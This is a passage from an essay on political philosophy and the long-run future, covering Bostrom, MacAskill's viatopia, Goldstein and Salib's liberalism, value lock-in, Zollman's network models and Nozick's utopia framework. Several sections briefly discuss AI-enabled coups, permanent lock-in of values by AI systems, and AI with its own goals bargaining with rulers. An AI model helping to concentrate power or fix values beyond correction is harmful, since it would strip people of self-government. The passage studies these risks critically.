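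Bostrom does not claim that an optimised future would be free of wrongdoing. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he says that his book sets aside the problems of controlling AI, governing its use and treating digital minds well in order to consider what would come afterwards. Crimes of poverty and desperation would presumably disappear, but rivalry would remain. His example is two billionaires who each want the longest yacht in the world, which no amount of economic growth can give to both.

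Bostrom also describes a more direct way to prevent wrongs. AI could make everyone's record visible to everyone else, as in a small village, so a swindler could no longer cheat one person and move on to the next. The same technology could dig up something a person said decades ago and damage her reputation. Bostrom says he doesn't know whether this would be good overall. Making records visible would bring a society closer to having no wrongs, but it could also make the no-release claim true for anyone who still committed one.

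Most of the interview is about purpose, and Bostrom builds his answer in layers. He starts with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too easily, and adds pleasure in something worthwhile, such as beauty or truth. People could also create artificial purposes, as golfers do when they set an arbitrary goal and rule out the easy ways of reaching it. More natural purposes would come from other people. If your friend wants you to do something yourself, and you care about what she wants, no machine can do it for you. Many traditions also continue only if people take part in them. Finally, Bostrom suspects that urgent needs now hide quieter values from us, as daylight hides the stars. Honouring one's ancestors is one example.

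According to Hammerton, Bostrom also argues that a life can have meaning through loving and appreciating what is good, even if it produces nothing good. Hammerton thinks this is plausible but incomplete, because Bostrom never works out how to weigh meaning against pleasure and the other goods that are supposed to make up for a loss of meaning.

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, finds some of the proposals gimmicky. For example, one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb makes a difference to somebody. He also asks how anyone could confess and atone if neurotechnology could remove their sinfulness. Such editing could achieve part of what atonement does. If Tom removed his readiness to lie, Maria would have better grounds for relying on him than any apology could give her. But by editing himself, he would not have acknowledged the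 lie that lost her a job or made up for it. Editing makes repair unnecessary only for people who use it before they wrong anybody. It then looks a lot like Mond's conditioning, except that people might choose it for themselves.

### Do some goods need evils?

A critic still has to say why a lack of things to forgive would be a loss. One answer is that the best goods depend on evils. *Evil and Omnipotence* (Mackie, 1955) examines this answer as a defence of belief in an all-powerful and wholly good God. Mackie calls pain and misery first-order evils, and pleasure and happiness first-order goods. A second-order good logically requires a first-order evil, as sympathy requires suffering and heroism requires danger. Better technology can remove a merely causal link, such as the one between surgery and pain, but it can't remove a logical one, so it can't produce sympathy with suffering where nobody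 suffers. A believer can then say that God permits pain because sympathy and heroism are worth more than the pain they involve.

Mackie thinks this fails because there are also second-order evils, such as cruelty, callousness and cowardice, and a God who cared most about second-order goods would be most concerned to eliminate these evils. Believers could try to justify cruelty by a third-order good that requires it, but that good would also have an opposite, which would then need justifying.

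In this scheme forgiveness is a third-order good, since it requires a wrong and not just pain. Its opposites include revenge and lifelong grudges, so a planner who left some cruelty in the world to make forgiveness possible would get those as well. The argument does not guarantee that people would forgive more often than they took revenge. Mackie also discusses the cruder idea that good can exist only if evil exists as its counterpart, and observes that a minute dose of evil would be enough. Similarly, if a good society has to contain some forgiveness, one petty theft could provide the occasion for it. Few critics of optimised futures would be satisfied by that, which suggests that they are worried about something other than the complete absence of forgiveness.

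In "Supralapsarianism, or 'O Felix Culpa'" (2004), Alvin Plantinga makes the bolder claim that God made a world with sin in it because the best worlds contain the Incarnation and the atonement, in which God becomes human and suffers to redeem sinners. He argues that atonement is impossible unless someone has sinned. *Felix culpa* means "happy fault" and comes from an Easter hymn that calls Adam's sin happy because it brought so great a redeemer.

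In *Plantinga on "Felix Culpa"*, Adams (2008) distinguishes a strong and a moderate version of Plantinga's premise. On the strong version, only worlds with Incarnation and atonement can reach a certain level of goodness. The moderate version compares only worlds that contain the same free creatures, and holds that it is better for those creatures to sin and be offered redemption than never to sin. On this version, a sinless world with ten times as many creatures might still be better than either of the worlds compared.

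The argument is much weaker without the theology. Plantinga gives this towering value to something God does, not to forgiveness in general. It is hard to see why Maria's forgiving Tom should outweigh the lie, the lost job and all the other wrongs a planner would have to leave in place. Adams objects even to the theological version, arguing that a Monet painting may need a blob of ugly green, but a God who lets people suffer to improve the whole has not yet shown them any love or mercy. Plantinga answers that it isn't always wrong to treat people as means, since employers routinely do so. Adams thinks he still has to explain how the people who sin and suffer benefit. A planner who kept wrongs for the sake of forgiveness would have to give Maria the same explanation.

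### Medicine and disease

All these arguments face a simpler objection, which is that nobody should want disease so that there can be medicine. A world without illness would give doctors fewer chances to show skill, patience and courage, but it would still be monstrous for a doctor to infect a village to create such a chance. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) quotes a footnote in which Bostrom mocks a similar attitude to nature. He imagines an advanced civilisation that arrives on Earth and insists on preserving the ecosystem in its natural splendour, including its human "predator populations", such as psychopaths.

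The objection doesn't show that forgiveness is worthless. Some friends say that quarrelling and making up brought them closer than ever, and they may be right, but they couldn't have arranged it. If Tom had lied about Maria to enjoy being close to her after she forgave him, he would not regret the lie, and she would be forgiving him in the mistaken belief that he did. People can be glad of what came out of a wrong without ever having had a reason to want the wrong itself. They can also be forgiving without ever having anything to forgive, just as a brave person may never meet danger, so people in a society without wrongs need not be hard-hearted.

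David Hume thought that a virtue could lose its point in this way. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines that nature gives everyone more than they could possibly want. Nobody would divide things into mine and yours, so justice, by which he mainly meant respect for property, would be useless. It would also be useless if everyone cared as much about other people's interests as about their own. Hume did not count this as a loss, and thought that every other social virtue would flourish amid such plenty. If forgiveness is like justice as he understood it, a society that no longer needs forgiveness is no worse off without it.

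Abundance would not make forgiveness useless as quickly as it would property. It removes the motive for most theft but not for betrayal. Two sisters can love the same man, and a father can have a favourite child, however much there is to eat. This may be why the World State in *Brave New World*, which already has abundance, also abolishes the family and discourages love. In Bostrom's solved world, people keep their attachments and rely on them for purpose, so they also still wrong those they are attached to.

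### When the best choice still lets someone down

Pluralists have a stronger reply that works even if nobody behaves badly. If values conflict irreducibly, as Berlin held, even the best available choice can wrong someone, and the best possible society will still need moral repair.

Bernard Williams's "Ethical Consistency" (1965) makes the classic case that moral conflicts are more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief. Someone who discovers that two of her beliefs conflict has a reason to drop one once she decides that the other is true. If two of her desires conflict, she can satisfy one and still want what she gave up. Agamemnon, who sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail, may be certain that he acted for the best and still regret what he did to her, and his regret need not be irrational. Philosophers call her unmet claim on him a "moral remainder".

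Suppose Ines lives in a solved world. Her brother is leaving for a distant star and will never come back, and she promises to spend his last evening with him. She also promises her oldest friend to speak at the friend's wedding a month later. Then a solar storm delays the launch until the day after the wedding, and nobody can move either event. Neither promise was careless, and neither person wants a machine or a recording in her place. As far as Ines can tell, being with her brother is worth 10 and speaking at the wedding is worth 7, so she goes to her brother.

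If Ines breaks a promise to a friend because another option scores 10, the highest score available, and keeping the promise scores 7, a planner with a single objective records only the 10. But the higher score doesn't release Ines from her promise. Her friend can fairly expect Ines to tell her at once, apologise, and make it up to her if she can. If Ines instead waited a week and then justified herself by the scores, her friend would have a second reason to feel wronged.

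Technology doesn't save Ines from having to break one of these promises, because only she can keep them. For the same reason, the promises give her something worth doing, which is the kind of purpose Bostrom hopes will survive.

Both promises in the example involve the same value, keeping faith with people, so it doesn't show that there are several basic values, as some pluralists would like. It does suggest that a claim can belong to a particular person and that meeting someone else's claim doesn't cancel it. The example also makes a clearer case for repair than for forgiveness. If Ines did the best she could, her friend has something to forgive only on the wider view of forgiveness, which covers being let down.

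A monist can explain Ines's regret without admitting that she wronged anyone. The utilitarian R. M. Hare, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), separated the simple principles people live by every day from the critical reasoning they need when those principles conflict. People who could break a promise without a qualm would break too many, so it is best if everyone grows up to feel bad about it. On this account, Ines's regret is a sign of good upbringing, and her apology assures her friend that she takes promises seriously. A good plan for society would encourage both because they are useful, but neither shows that she did anything wrong, since every alternative was worse.

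The monist and the pluralist recommend nearly the same behaviour, and they disagree only when an apology is no longer useful. Suppose that Ines is about to die, and that an apology would do her friend neither good nor harm. The monist must say there is no longer any reason to apologise, while the pluralist can say that Ines still owes the apology. Many people will side with the pluralist. The monist can answer that their reaction comes from training that didn't cover such unusual cases. That may explain the reaction, but it doesn't show that the reaction is mistaken, because a feeling can be both useful and correct.

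A planner could also try to prevent such conflicts, as Ruth Barcan Marcus recommended for both people and institutions in "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980). An AI system might warn Ines before she made a risky promise, or add a clause releasing her if something more important came up. Warnings would help, but each new clause makes the promise worth less to the person who receives it, and Ines promises very little if she may break her word whenever the total favours doing so.

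### Wanting people who could do wrong

John tells Mond that he wants sin. He would have a better case if he wanted people to be free to sin, because he could then be delighted by a year without a murder, which should disappoint anyone who wants wrongs to happen.

Some defenders of God say that free people are bound to do wrong sometimes. Mackie replies that if a person can freely choose the good once, there is no contradiction in her freely choosing it every time, so God could have made people who always do. He thinks anyone who insists that free people must sometimes choose badly is using "freedom" to mean randomness, which is not worth having. In his earlier work, Plantinga answers that God cannot settle how free creatures will choose, and that perhaps every possible free creature would go wrong at least once, whatever its circumstances. Adams explains that Plantinga needed this only to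 be possible, because he was rebutting a charge of contradiction.

If Mackie is right, a society can be free and still contain no wrongs. Its members could lie and steal, but they would know why they shouldn't and would choose not to. Mond's citizens behave almost as well, but he says that they can't help it, and he locks away the books that might make them wonder. The important difference is whether people can understand and reject the reasons for behaving well. A planner who raises people by giving them reasons can hope for a society without wrongs, but cannot guarantee one.

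In a large society, even very rare wrongs add up. Moorhouse and MacAskill's common-sense utopia has a hundred billion people. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of seriously wronging somebody each year, there would be 100,000 serious wrongs a year. A planner would have to reduce each person's chance to below one in a hundred billion to expect fewer than one. If her objective counts every bad heavily and gives freedom no weight, she has a reason to keep reducing it, and her methods would probably come to resemble Mond's. If she stops earlier to protect people's freedom, she will need ways for up to a hundred thousand people a year to make amends and start again.

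## Steering without a fixed destination: viatopia, the long reflection and liberal institutions

MacAskill thinks that few possible futures come close to the best one, and that nobody yet knows which they are. Someone who believes both can't aim directly for the best society or trust that any pleasant society will be good enough. He proposes aiming first for a society that is well placed to work out where to go next. *Liberalism Forever* (2026), by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib, defends markets and democracy for the far future. It proposes choosing good institutions instead and letting society's direction emerge from them. Neither plan needs people to agree at the start on which society is best. The dissent claim depends on whether people with unpopular values keep their place permanently or only until everyone else has made up their minds.

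### A place to pass through

MacAskill's short essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) uses the term for a society that has not reached a near-best future but is on course for one, even if nobody in it yet knows what that future would look like. The name means "by way of this place". He compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open. He is thinking of the arrival of superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in every field, which he expects to force many enormous decisions in a short time.

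MacAskill contrasts this approach with two others. Utopians work out the ideal society and aim for it. He says their record is bad, because nearly every utopia since Plato's *Republic* looks dystopian to later readers, and he expects ours would too. The other approach, which the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks this gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. Someone who only fixes urgent problems has no way to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom and security first.

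Popper's own version of the objection is harder to dismiss. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he allowed that a piecemeal reformer might have an ideal society in mind, but he objected to rebuilding a whole society to match it. A few people would need great power to do that, and if they silenced complaints, they could not find out whether it was working. It would also take so long that people's goals might change before it was finished. By contrast, a reformer who introduces unemployment insurance can see what it does and change it. Whether Popper's objection applies to viatopia therefore depends on how much of society people would have to rebuild to reach it.

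MacAskill's provisional list of conditions has two parts. He models the first on John Rawls's "primary goods", which are things that rational people want whatever else they want. The equivalents for a society might include:

- plenty of material goods
- advanced science and technology
- enough cooperation to prevent wars and other contests that leave everyone worse off
- the ability to gain from trade
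- very low risks of catastrophe

The second part consists of conditions that would help a society to steer:

- a wide variety of futures that remain possible
- people who are able and willing to reflect on their values
- collective deliberation in which better arguments win out over time
- decision procedures that help people to realise what they value
- enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements

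*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026), a copy of the essay with footnotes and readers' replies, also defines viatopia formally. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. This definition includes none of the ten conditions. A society with a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction would qualify, although it would fail the condition about catastrophes.

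One reader, David Mathers, asked why people who are bad at designing utopias should be any better at designing viatopias. The example of the teenager's education is a fair answer for the first part of the list, since wealth and safety are useful for most purposes, but it works less well for the second part. Wei Dai, another reader, objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so they will also disagree about whether the better ones are winning. He thinks solving this would take a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, convincing enough for everyone to accept.

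Mathers also noticed that the essay doesn't mention concentrated power. MacAskill discusses the subject in an interview recorded a month later, which Wiblin (2026) summarises in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*. He strongly favours spreading power widely. He says that any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views even after reflecting on them, and that people reflect better when others can push back. He compares viatopia with the convention that wrote the United States Constitution, because its members agreed on a process that allowed experiments and left the outcome open.

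That comparison is less reassuring than he intends. The delegates in 1787 barred Congress from ending the import of slaves before 1808 and ruled out amending that clause until then. People who design a process can use it to protect a wrong for as long as they choose, and those harmed may have had no say in the design.

MacAskill promised later essays on what a viatopia would look like in practice. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page, which lists his articles up to late April 2026, has no other title containing "viatopia", but some of the articles cover parts of the subject, such as one on a global convention to govern very rapid AI progress.

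### A pause to think

Viatopia grew out of an earlier idea, the long reflection, which MacAskill promoted with the philosopher Toby Ord. The long reflection is a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a flourishing society would be. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord made it the second of three stages, after humanity makes itself safe and before it sets out to fulfil its potential. MacAskill wrote in 2022 that it would be worth spending many centuries on this reflection before doing anything irreversible, such as locking in a set of values or spreading to other stars. He now treats the long reflection as one form a viatopia could take.

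Goldstein and Salib suspect that a long reflection would be illiberal in practice. Free societies grow, and an economy growing at 3% a year would be more than 360 times as large after 200 years. Growth on that scale changes the world people are reflecting on, so a society that wanted to finish reflecting first would have to block growth, perhaps by banning space settlement and AI development. If reflection can instead continue alongside ordinary growth and debate, liberal societies have been doing it for centuries, and it is unclear what supporters of a long reflection want to add.

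A middle option is to forbid only what nobody could undo. Since 1959, the Antarctic Treaty has kept its members from making new claims to territory in Antarctica, and their economies have grown many times over. A similar treaty could stop anyone from claiming distant galaxies while life on Earth went on changing. The loss from waiting would be modest if Bostrom is right that even a small reduction in the risk of extinction is worth millions of years of delay. But a weaker charge of illiberalism would still apply, because somebody would have to enforce the treaty against people who saw no reason to wait, and there would probably be more of them the longer the reflection lasted.

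A shorter reflection would need less enforcement. MacAskill now says in a footnote that the reflection might not take long in calendar time, because superintelligent AI could do a lot of thinking quickly. Stefan Torges takes the opposite view in the subtitle of *How long is the long reflection?*, written for Forethought, where he says that AI can speed up learning but not "becoming". People might need to live with an idea for years before they could tell whether they accepted it.

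Goldstein and Salib raise a different problem with leaving the thinking to machines. Suppose an AI system reflects for the equivalent of millions of years and reaches conclusions that most people reject. Either somebody forces people to obey it, or it argues its case like any other participant and may persuade hardly anyone. If it only argues, its opponents keep their place in the debate, but its reflection may not change much.

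### Choosing institutions instead of outcomes

Goldstein and Salib agree that nobody can say with confidence which state of the world would be best, but they think there is plenty of evidence about which institutions are most likely to lead to good states. People who write about the long-run future often confuse these two questions. Goldstein and Salib compare many of today's long-term thinkers to Karl Marx, who correctly identified forces that pushed wages down and concentrated wealth, but wrongly predicted a crisis that only revolution could resolve. Markets and elected governments adapted in ways he could not have foreseen. They imagine a civilisation of countless planets that still has markets and elections, with looser common rules at each wider level of government.

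Goldstein and Salib first defend markets as a way to reveal what people know. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is held only by particular workers and customers, who often could not put it into words. People reveal this knowledge by choosing among real goods at real prices. Goldstein and Salib doubt that even a very capable AI planner could do without these choices, because some of the information may not exist until somebody makes them.

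In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott gives the best-known example of what a planner can miss. Officials in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony came to value forests by the timber they would yield, and foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce. The first planting grew very well, partly because the old forest had enriched the soil. Later plantings did worse, and Scott cites production losses of 20 to 30%. From the beginning, villagers also lost the grazing, firewood and medicines they had depended on, but nobody measured those losses.

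The economist Brad DeLong argued in a review of the book that Scott had rediscovered Hayek's case against central planning without admitting it. If so, the remedy might be a market. But Scott says in the book that large-scale capitalism simplifies and homogenises as much as any state, and a private owner who sold only timber would have had the same reason to plant spruce. The falling yields were a failure even by the foresters' own measure, so a more patient forester might have avoided them while still ignoring the villagers.

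Economists have also proved that under ideal conditions a market leaves no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off. But Ord pointed out, in reply to a reader of MacAskill, that a world can meet this standard even if one person is doing wonderfully and eight billion are in misery. Goldstein and Salib therefore rely on taxes and transfers to correct the distribution, which is one reason they want democracy as well as markets.

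Democracy's main advantage for their purposes is that it corrects errors, a point they take partly from Popper. Voters can notice that things are going badly and vote the government out without knowing which policy would be best. The losers accept the result because they may win next time, so a defeated party gets a second chance and no policy is final. Elections, parliaments and rights also allow groups with conflicting values to compromise. The authors expect this to matter more in future, when AI systems and people with enhanced minds may disagree about more things than people do now, and when a dictator might live for thousands of years.

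But elections correct only errors that voters notice and care about. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry most about futures that lose nearly all their value without anyone in them complaining. If a society owned digital minds that could suffer but not vote, and the owners were content, no government would lose an election over the suffering. Goldstein and Salib leave open how much of a vote AI systems should have. They consider capping the AIs' total share of the vote, because copying an AI is cheap and whoever could afford the most copies might otherwise buy every election. The cap would protect human voters, but it would also limit the AIs' power to correct errors that harm them.

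### A certain 45% against a chance of 50%

Goldstein and Salib use an example to show how pursuing viatopia and supporting liberalism could favour different strategies. In the first strategy, a small group with good morals seizes power, ends democracy and steers society indefinitely. This has a 20% chance of success, and success would produce a society with an expected value of 50% of the possible maximum, just enough for a viatopia. In the second, society keeps its markets and elections and is certain to have an expected value of 45%. If failure counts as zero, the coup has an expected value of 10% (20% × 50%), less than a quarter of the liberal strategy's, but only the coup could lead to a viatopia. They say they are not certain which strategy MacAskill's view recommends.

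The example is a good objection to treating the 50% line as a target and maximising the chance of crossing it, but MacAskill probably doesn't do this. He argues for improving the future by multiplying probabilities by values, which would favour the certain 45%. He also counts a society's whole history as part of the outcome. Someone who accepts his definition can therefore hold that a future that began with a dictator seizing power could not be near-best, however kindly the dictator ruled afterwards.

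The example causes more trouble for the paper's own stated standard, which is simply to favour whichever institutions are likely to produce the most value. If the plotters became competent enough to have more than a 90% chance of success, the coup would be worth more than 45% in expectation. The standard would then recommend it, because the people who would lose their votes count only through the effect on total value. The paper also considers a liberal society that is certain to achieve only 15%, in which case the coup needs just a 30% chance of success to be equally good. If liberalism achieved 10%, which the paper says could be acceptable if nothing else did better, the original coup with its 20% chance would be exactly as good.

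They could reply that nobody should be 90% sure of such a plan. Small groups that seize power tend to overrate their abilities and their morals, and the liberal strategy doesn't depend on either. This is a strong reason to oppose any real coup, but it still makes pluralism a means to an end, and the case for pluralism weakens as people get better at predicting results. Goldstein and Salib concede that democracy's advantage in pooling voters' information will matter less as forecasting improves.

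Many other defences of moral diversity also treat it as a means. In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reports two reasons from a draft paper by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen. When people care intensely about different things, a society can pursue many goals at once, from curing cancer to helping the homeless. Some people will also develop unusual moral views, and although most of these will be mistaken, later generations may recognise a few as advances, as happened with the views of the first opponents of slavery. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* adds that diversity among the powerful makes bargains between values possible and plausibly improves reflection. Schwitzgebel's title also claims that diversity is valuable in itself. Without such a claim, a planner who was sure she had nothing left to learn would have no reason to keep people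 who disagreed with her.

### Could one set of values become permanent?

Such a planner would be most dangerous if her decision could never be reversed. Value lock-in means fixing one set of values for a very long time, so that later people cannot revise it. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI as capable as humans could make this possible. Human institutions drift because their founders die and their successors reinterpret what the founders wanted. A digital system could keep exact copies of its goals, correct errors in the copies, and consult a stored version of the original mind when a new case was unclear.

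Goldstein and Salib reply that this argument assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, which it would need to lock in its values and which no institution in history has had. Elections, separated powers and individual rights all exist to prevent such dominance. The three authors suggest that most of the world's major powers might agree to set up such an institution. Goldstein and Salib ask why groups with different values would permanently hand over their future when they already have contracts, laws and elections, which bind them only for as long as they find useful.

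The philosopher Eric Schliesser made a similar objection four years earlier. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, Schliesser (2022) observes that an agreement among most of the great powers would be close to world peace, which is a lot to assume. He also discusses MacAskill's example of the Hundred Schools of Thought, a time when many Chinese philosophies competed before one became dominant, also known as the Warring States period. Schliesser doesn't recommend war, but he thinks the lack of an empire helped to keep ideas diverse. He therefore thinks anyone who fears lock-in should study the institutions that prevent empires, and he complains that MacAskill hardly mentions them.

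Both objections show that technology alone doesn't produce lock-in, but they leave open the possibility that a dominant institution could arise. An agreement between great powers is one route, and conquest or a long lead in AI might be others. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious path to dominance if AI of this kind emerges in liberal democracies, but it might emerge elsewhere, or a democracy might stop being liberal first. History is a poor guide here because rulers have always needed soldiers and officials who could refuse to obey, and a ruler whose army and civil service consisted of loyal AI systems would not. *The value of moral diversity* describes this danger as an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group inside an AI company or a government takes power and keeps it permanently. Goldstein and Salib think that AI systems might have goals of their own and bargain with their rulers, but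 this gives little protection if the systems' goals match the ruler's exactly.

Lock-in doesn't require a world government either. In the imagined civilisation, some planets are fairly isolated and govern themselves. A ruler of just one such planet could fix its values permanently if nobody could leave and no outsider could intervene.

Their second answer is that lock-in may matter less than people fear. Markets give people what they want even when everyone is selfish, so a future with fixed and rather poor values could still go well. They admit this assumes that wellbeing consists in satisfying preferences. Mustapha Mond's citizens in *Brave New World* want what the state has conditioned them to want, so a well-run market would satisfy their preferences by selling them cheap soma.

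Liberalism that lasted forever would also be a kind of lock-in. Goldstein and Salib want to entrench some rules so that ordinary majorities can't change them, and they mention installing basic liberal values in every new AI as one possibility. MacAskill similarly wants arrangements that nobody can easily overturn. Fixing a procedure is less drastic than fixing a goal, because people can use the procedure to change nearly everything else. But a monastery that rejects voting, or a family that thinks its AI should share its faith, would still be subject to liberal values that it couldn't change by voting.

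### Why dissent can improve decisions

John Stuart Mill gives the classic argument for letting people be wrong in *On Liberty*. He says that people who silence an opinion because they think it is false assume that they cannot be mistaken. The opinion may be true. A mostly false opinion may still contain some truth that the accepted view has missed. Even if the accepted view is entirely true, people who never have to defend it will hold it as a prejudice and in time forget what it means.

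Mill's best example is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. He was the most powerful man in the world and, Mill thought, one of the wisest and gentlest, yet he persecuted the Christians because he sincerely believed they would bring society down. Mill wanted anyone tempted to suppress an opinion for the public good to ask whether they were wiser than Marcus Aurelius. A planner with good intentions and excellent advisers should ask the same question. Mill called the idea that truth always wins a pleasant falsehood, and pointed out that rulers had put down the Reformation many times before Luther. He thought the only advantage of a true opinion is that people can rediscover it after it has been suppressed.

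Mill also expected serious disagreements to become rarer as knowledge grew and people settled one question after another. He thought this was both inevitable and necessary, but that people would lose something by it. He therefore wanted teachers to find a substitute, such as making students argue against what everybody now believed. So he thought that even a society which had found the truth would need people to play the part of dissenters, though it is less clear from this argument alone whether it would need real ones. His next chapter gives a further reason to allow real differences. It treats individuality as one of the elements of wellbeing, so a society that chose everybody's way of life for them would make them worse off even if it chose well.

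The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed more precisely how a group can agree too soon. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), he simulated researchers who repeatedly choose between two treatments. The old one works half the time, and the new one is either slightly better or slightly worse, but nobody knows which. Each researcher starts with a random degree of confidence that the new treatment is better, and tests it only while she thinks it probably is. She updates her confidence using her own results and those of the researchers she is in contact with. If the new treatment is better but everyone comes to think it probably isn't, nobody tests it again and the group never discovers its mistake.

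In a standard version of the model, the better treatment succeeds 50.1% of the time, and each researcher runs 1,000 trials a round. The difference is so small that in about 46% of rounds a researcher using the better treatment sees fewer than 500 successes. Zollman compared groups in which everyone saw everyone's results with groups arranged in a ring, where each researcher saw only her two neighbours' results. The fully connected groups settled on an answer faster, but the rings found the right answer more often.

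To see why, take a simplified case in which the new treatment really is better, and three researchers start out 80%, 75% and 67% confident of this. A researcher who starts with confidence *c* and stops when it falls to one half has a chance of about (1 − *c*)/*c* of wrongly giving up, which is the same as her starting odds against the treatment. If the treatment is better, those odds stay the same on average as evidence comes in, and they end up either near 0 or at 1 (even odds), where she quits. The chance of ending at 1 must therefore equal her starting odds, which are 25%, 33% and 50% for the three researchers.

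If three researchers share all their results, their confidence in the better treatment rises and falls together, and testing continues until the most confident of them gives up. There is a 25% chance that she does, and by then the others have given up too. If they work separately, the chance that all three give up is 25% × 33% × 50%, or about 4%, but a researcher who stays with the better treatment can't tell the others. A large ring, in which each researcher shares results only with two neighbours, keeps some of this independence while still letting good results spread.

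Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) applies the idea to stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers abandoned the theory that bacteria caused ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize. Zollman suggests that somebody might have found the bacteria sooner if fewer people had heard of the 1954 study. He also found that stubborn researchers can protect a good idea, just as poor communication can, but that a group with both could disagree indefinitely. He concluded that a research community needs diversity only temporarily.

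Later work has narrowed the result. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran the model with other settings and found that limited communication helps only when learning is hard because the groups are small, the treatments are nearly equal and each batch of evidence is weak. Experiments with people have had mixed results. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) had groups of 16 people search for the best spot on a hidden landscape. The groups that shared information more efficiently did better, even though this kind of problem was thought to favour less efficient sharing. Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016) found that partly connected groups produced more complex inventions than fully connected ones, because their members had tried different routes and could later combine them.

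The evidence supports keeping some independent groups when a question is difficult and a wrong answer would end the inquiry. Questions about humanity's long-run values probably fit that description better than most medical trials do. But every version of the model has a right answer that the group should eventually adopt. MacAskill hopes for something similar in a footnote about a "morally exploratory world", in which people's free choices would lead the best societies to win out over time. If Berlin is right that some good ways of life have no common measure, there may be no single best society. The model would then give no reason for the contemplative community and the adventurous one ever to merge.

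### Laws that nobody can break

Some dissenters act on their views without permission. Goldstein and Salib count among AI's potential benefits that it could make detecting fraud and monitoring compliance with contracts cheaper. The same technology could let a government enforce every law against everyone. In *We Should All Have Something to Hide* (2013), the cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike argues that such enforcement would have prevented some of the best legal changes of recent decades. Minnesota legalised same-sex marriage in 2013, but gay sex had been illegal there until 2001. If the police had caught everyone who broke that law, he argues, few people could have learned from their own lives or their neighbours' that such relationships did no harm. Likewise, voters could hardly have judged that cannabis should be legal if nobody had ever used it.

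The argument is strongest when a government makes disobedience impossible, and weaker when it only punishes every offence. In 1998 police in Texas arrested two men for having sex in one man's apartment, and the case led the Supreme Court to strike down the remaining American sodomy laws in 2003. The law came before the court because the men had broken it and been arrested. If a device prevented people from breaking a law, there would be no defendant to challenge it or to win a jury's sympathy.

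Lax enforcement also has victims. According to a 2020 report by the American Civil Liberties Union, black Americans were 3.6 times as likely as white Americans to be arrested for possessing cannabis, although both groups used it at similar rates. The people whom the police left alone were free to experiment, while others got criminal records. Such leniency can also help a bad law survive, because the most influential voters seldom feel its effects. Ulysses Grant said in his first inaugural address, in 1869, that he knew no better way to get a bad law repealed than to enforce it strictly.

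Grant's method works only if those who suffer under the law, or people who care about them, have enough votes to repeal it. Strict enforcement against a small and unpopular group may last for generations. A government can keep experiments possible more fairly by permitting them openly. Switzerland has allowed trials in which registered adults buy cannabis legally while researchers study the effects on them. Everyone in the trial has the same protection, and nobody depends on a police officer's leniency. But a legislature will permit such a trial only once enough of its members suspect that the law may be wrong, and by then many thousands of people in Switzerland had been breaking it for decades.

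## Many communities side by side: Nozick's framework and bargains between values

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick describes a society whose members can try out entire ways of life without asking a legislature, or anyone else, for permission that could be refused. The first two parts of the book defend individual rights and a very small state. Nozick wanted the third part, on utopia, to persuade even readers who rejected his view of rights.

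### Why one community won't suit everyone

Nozick lists several dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Picasso, Hugh Hefner, the Buddha and Frank Sinatra, and asks which society would be best for all of them. Would it be a city or a farming village? Would it have one religion, several or none? He sees no reason to expect an answer. Perhaps each person has one best kind of life, but those lives are too different to fit into one community. Or perhaps several very different lives tie as the best for the same person. A value monist can accept the first possibility, because even if only wellbeing matters, people may need different surroundings to flourish.

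To explain what a best society could mean for such people, Nozick imagines that anyone can create a world just by thinking of it, and that everyone in it can also think up another and leave. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can think of a lasting world they would rather live in. Exploitation makes a world unstable, because anyone who gets less than she contributes can find a better offer elsewhere. But a creator could imagine inhabitants who want nothing more than to be his slaves, so Nozick forbids creators to design people in ways that they know will make them want to stay. Mustapha Mond's government in *Brave New World* designs people in this way.

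The real-world counterpart, which Nozick calls the framework, is a wide range of communities. People can join any community that will accept them, reshape it, and leave when they like. A minimal state protects everyone against violence, theft and fraud, and does little else. The communities need not be libertarian. One could abolish private property and another could require daily prayer, as long as members are free to leave.

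Nozick also thought filtering was a better way to find good communities than designing them. Filtering means starting with many attempts and discarding the failures, which suits people who can't describe what they want but can recognise some of what they don't want. In the framework, people filter communities by leaving them. Some communities empty out, others change their rules and grow, and later founders learn from both. According to a passage quoted in Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), human relationships are so complex that, even if one ideal pattern for society existed, planners would be "enormously unlikely" to find it.

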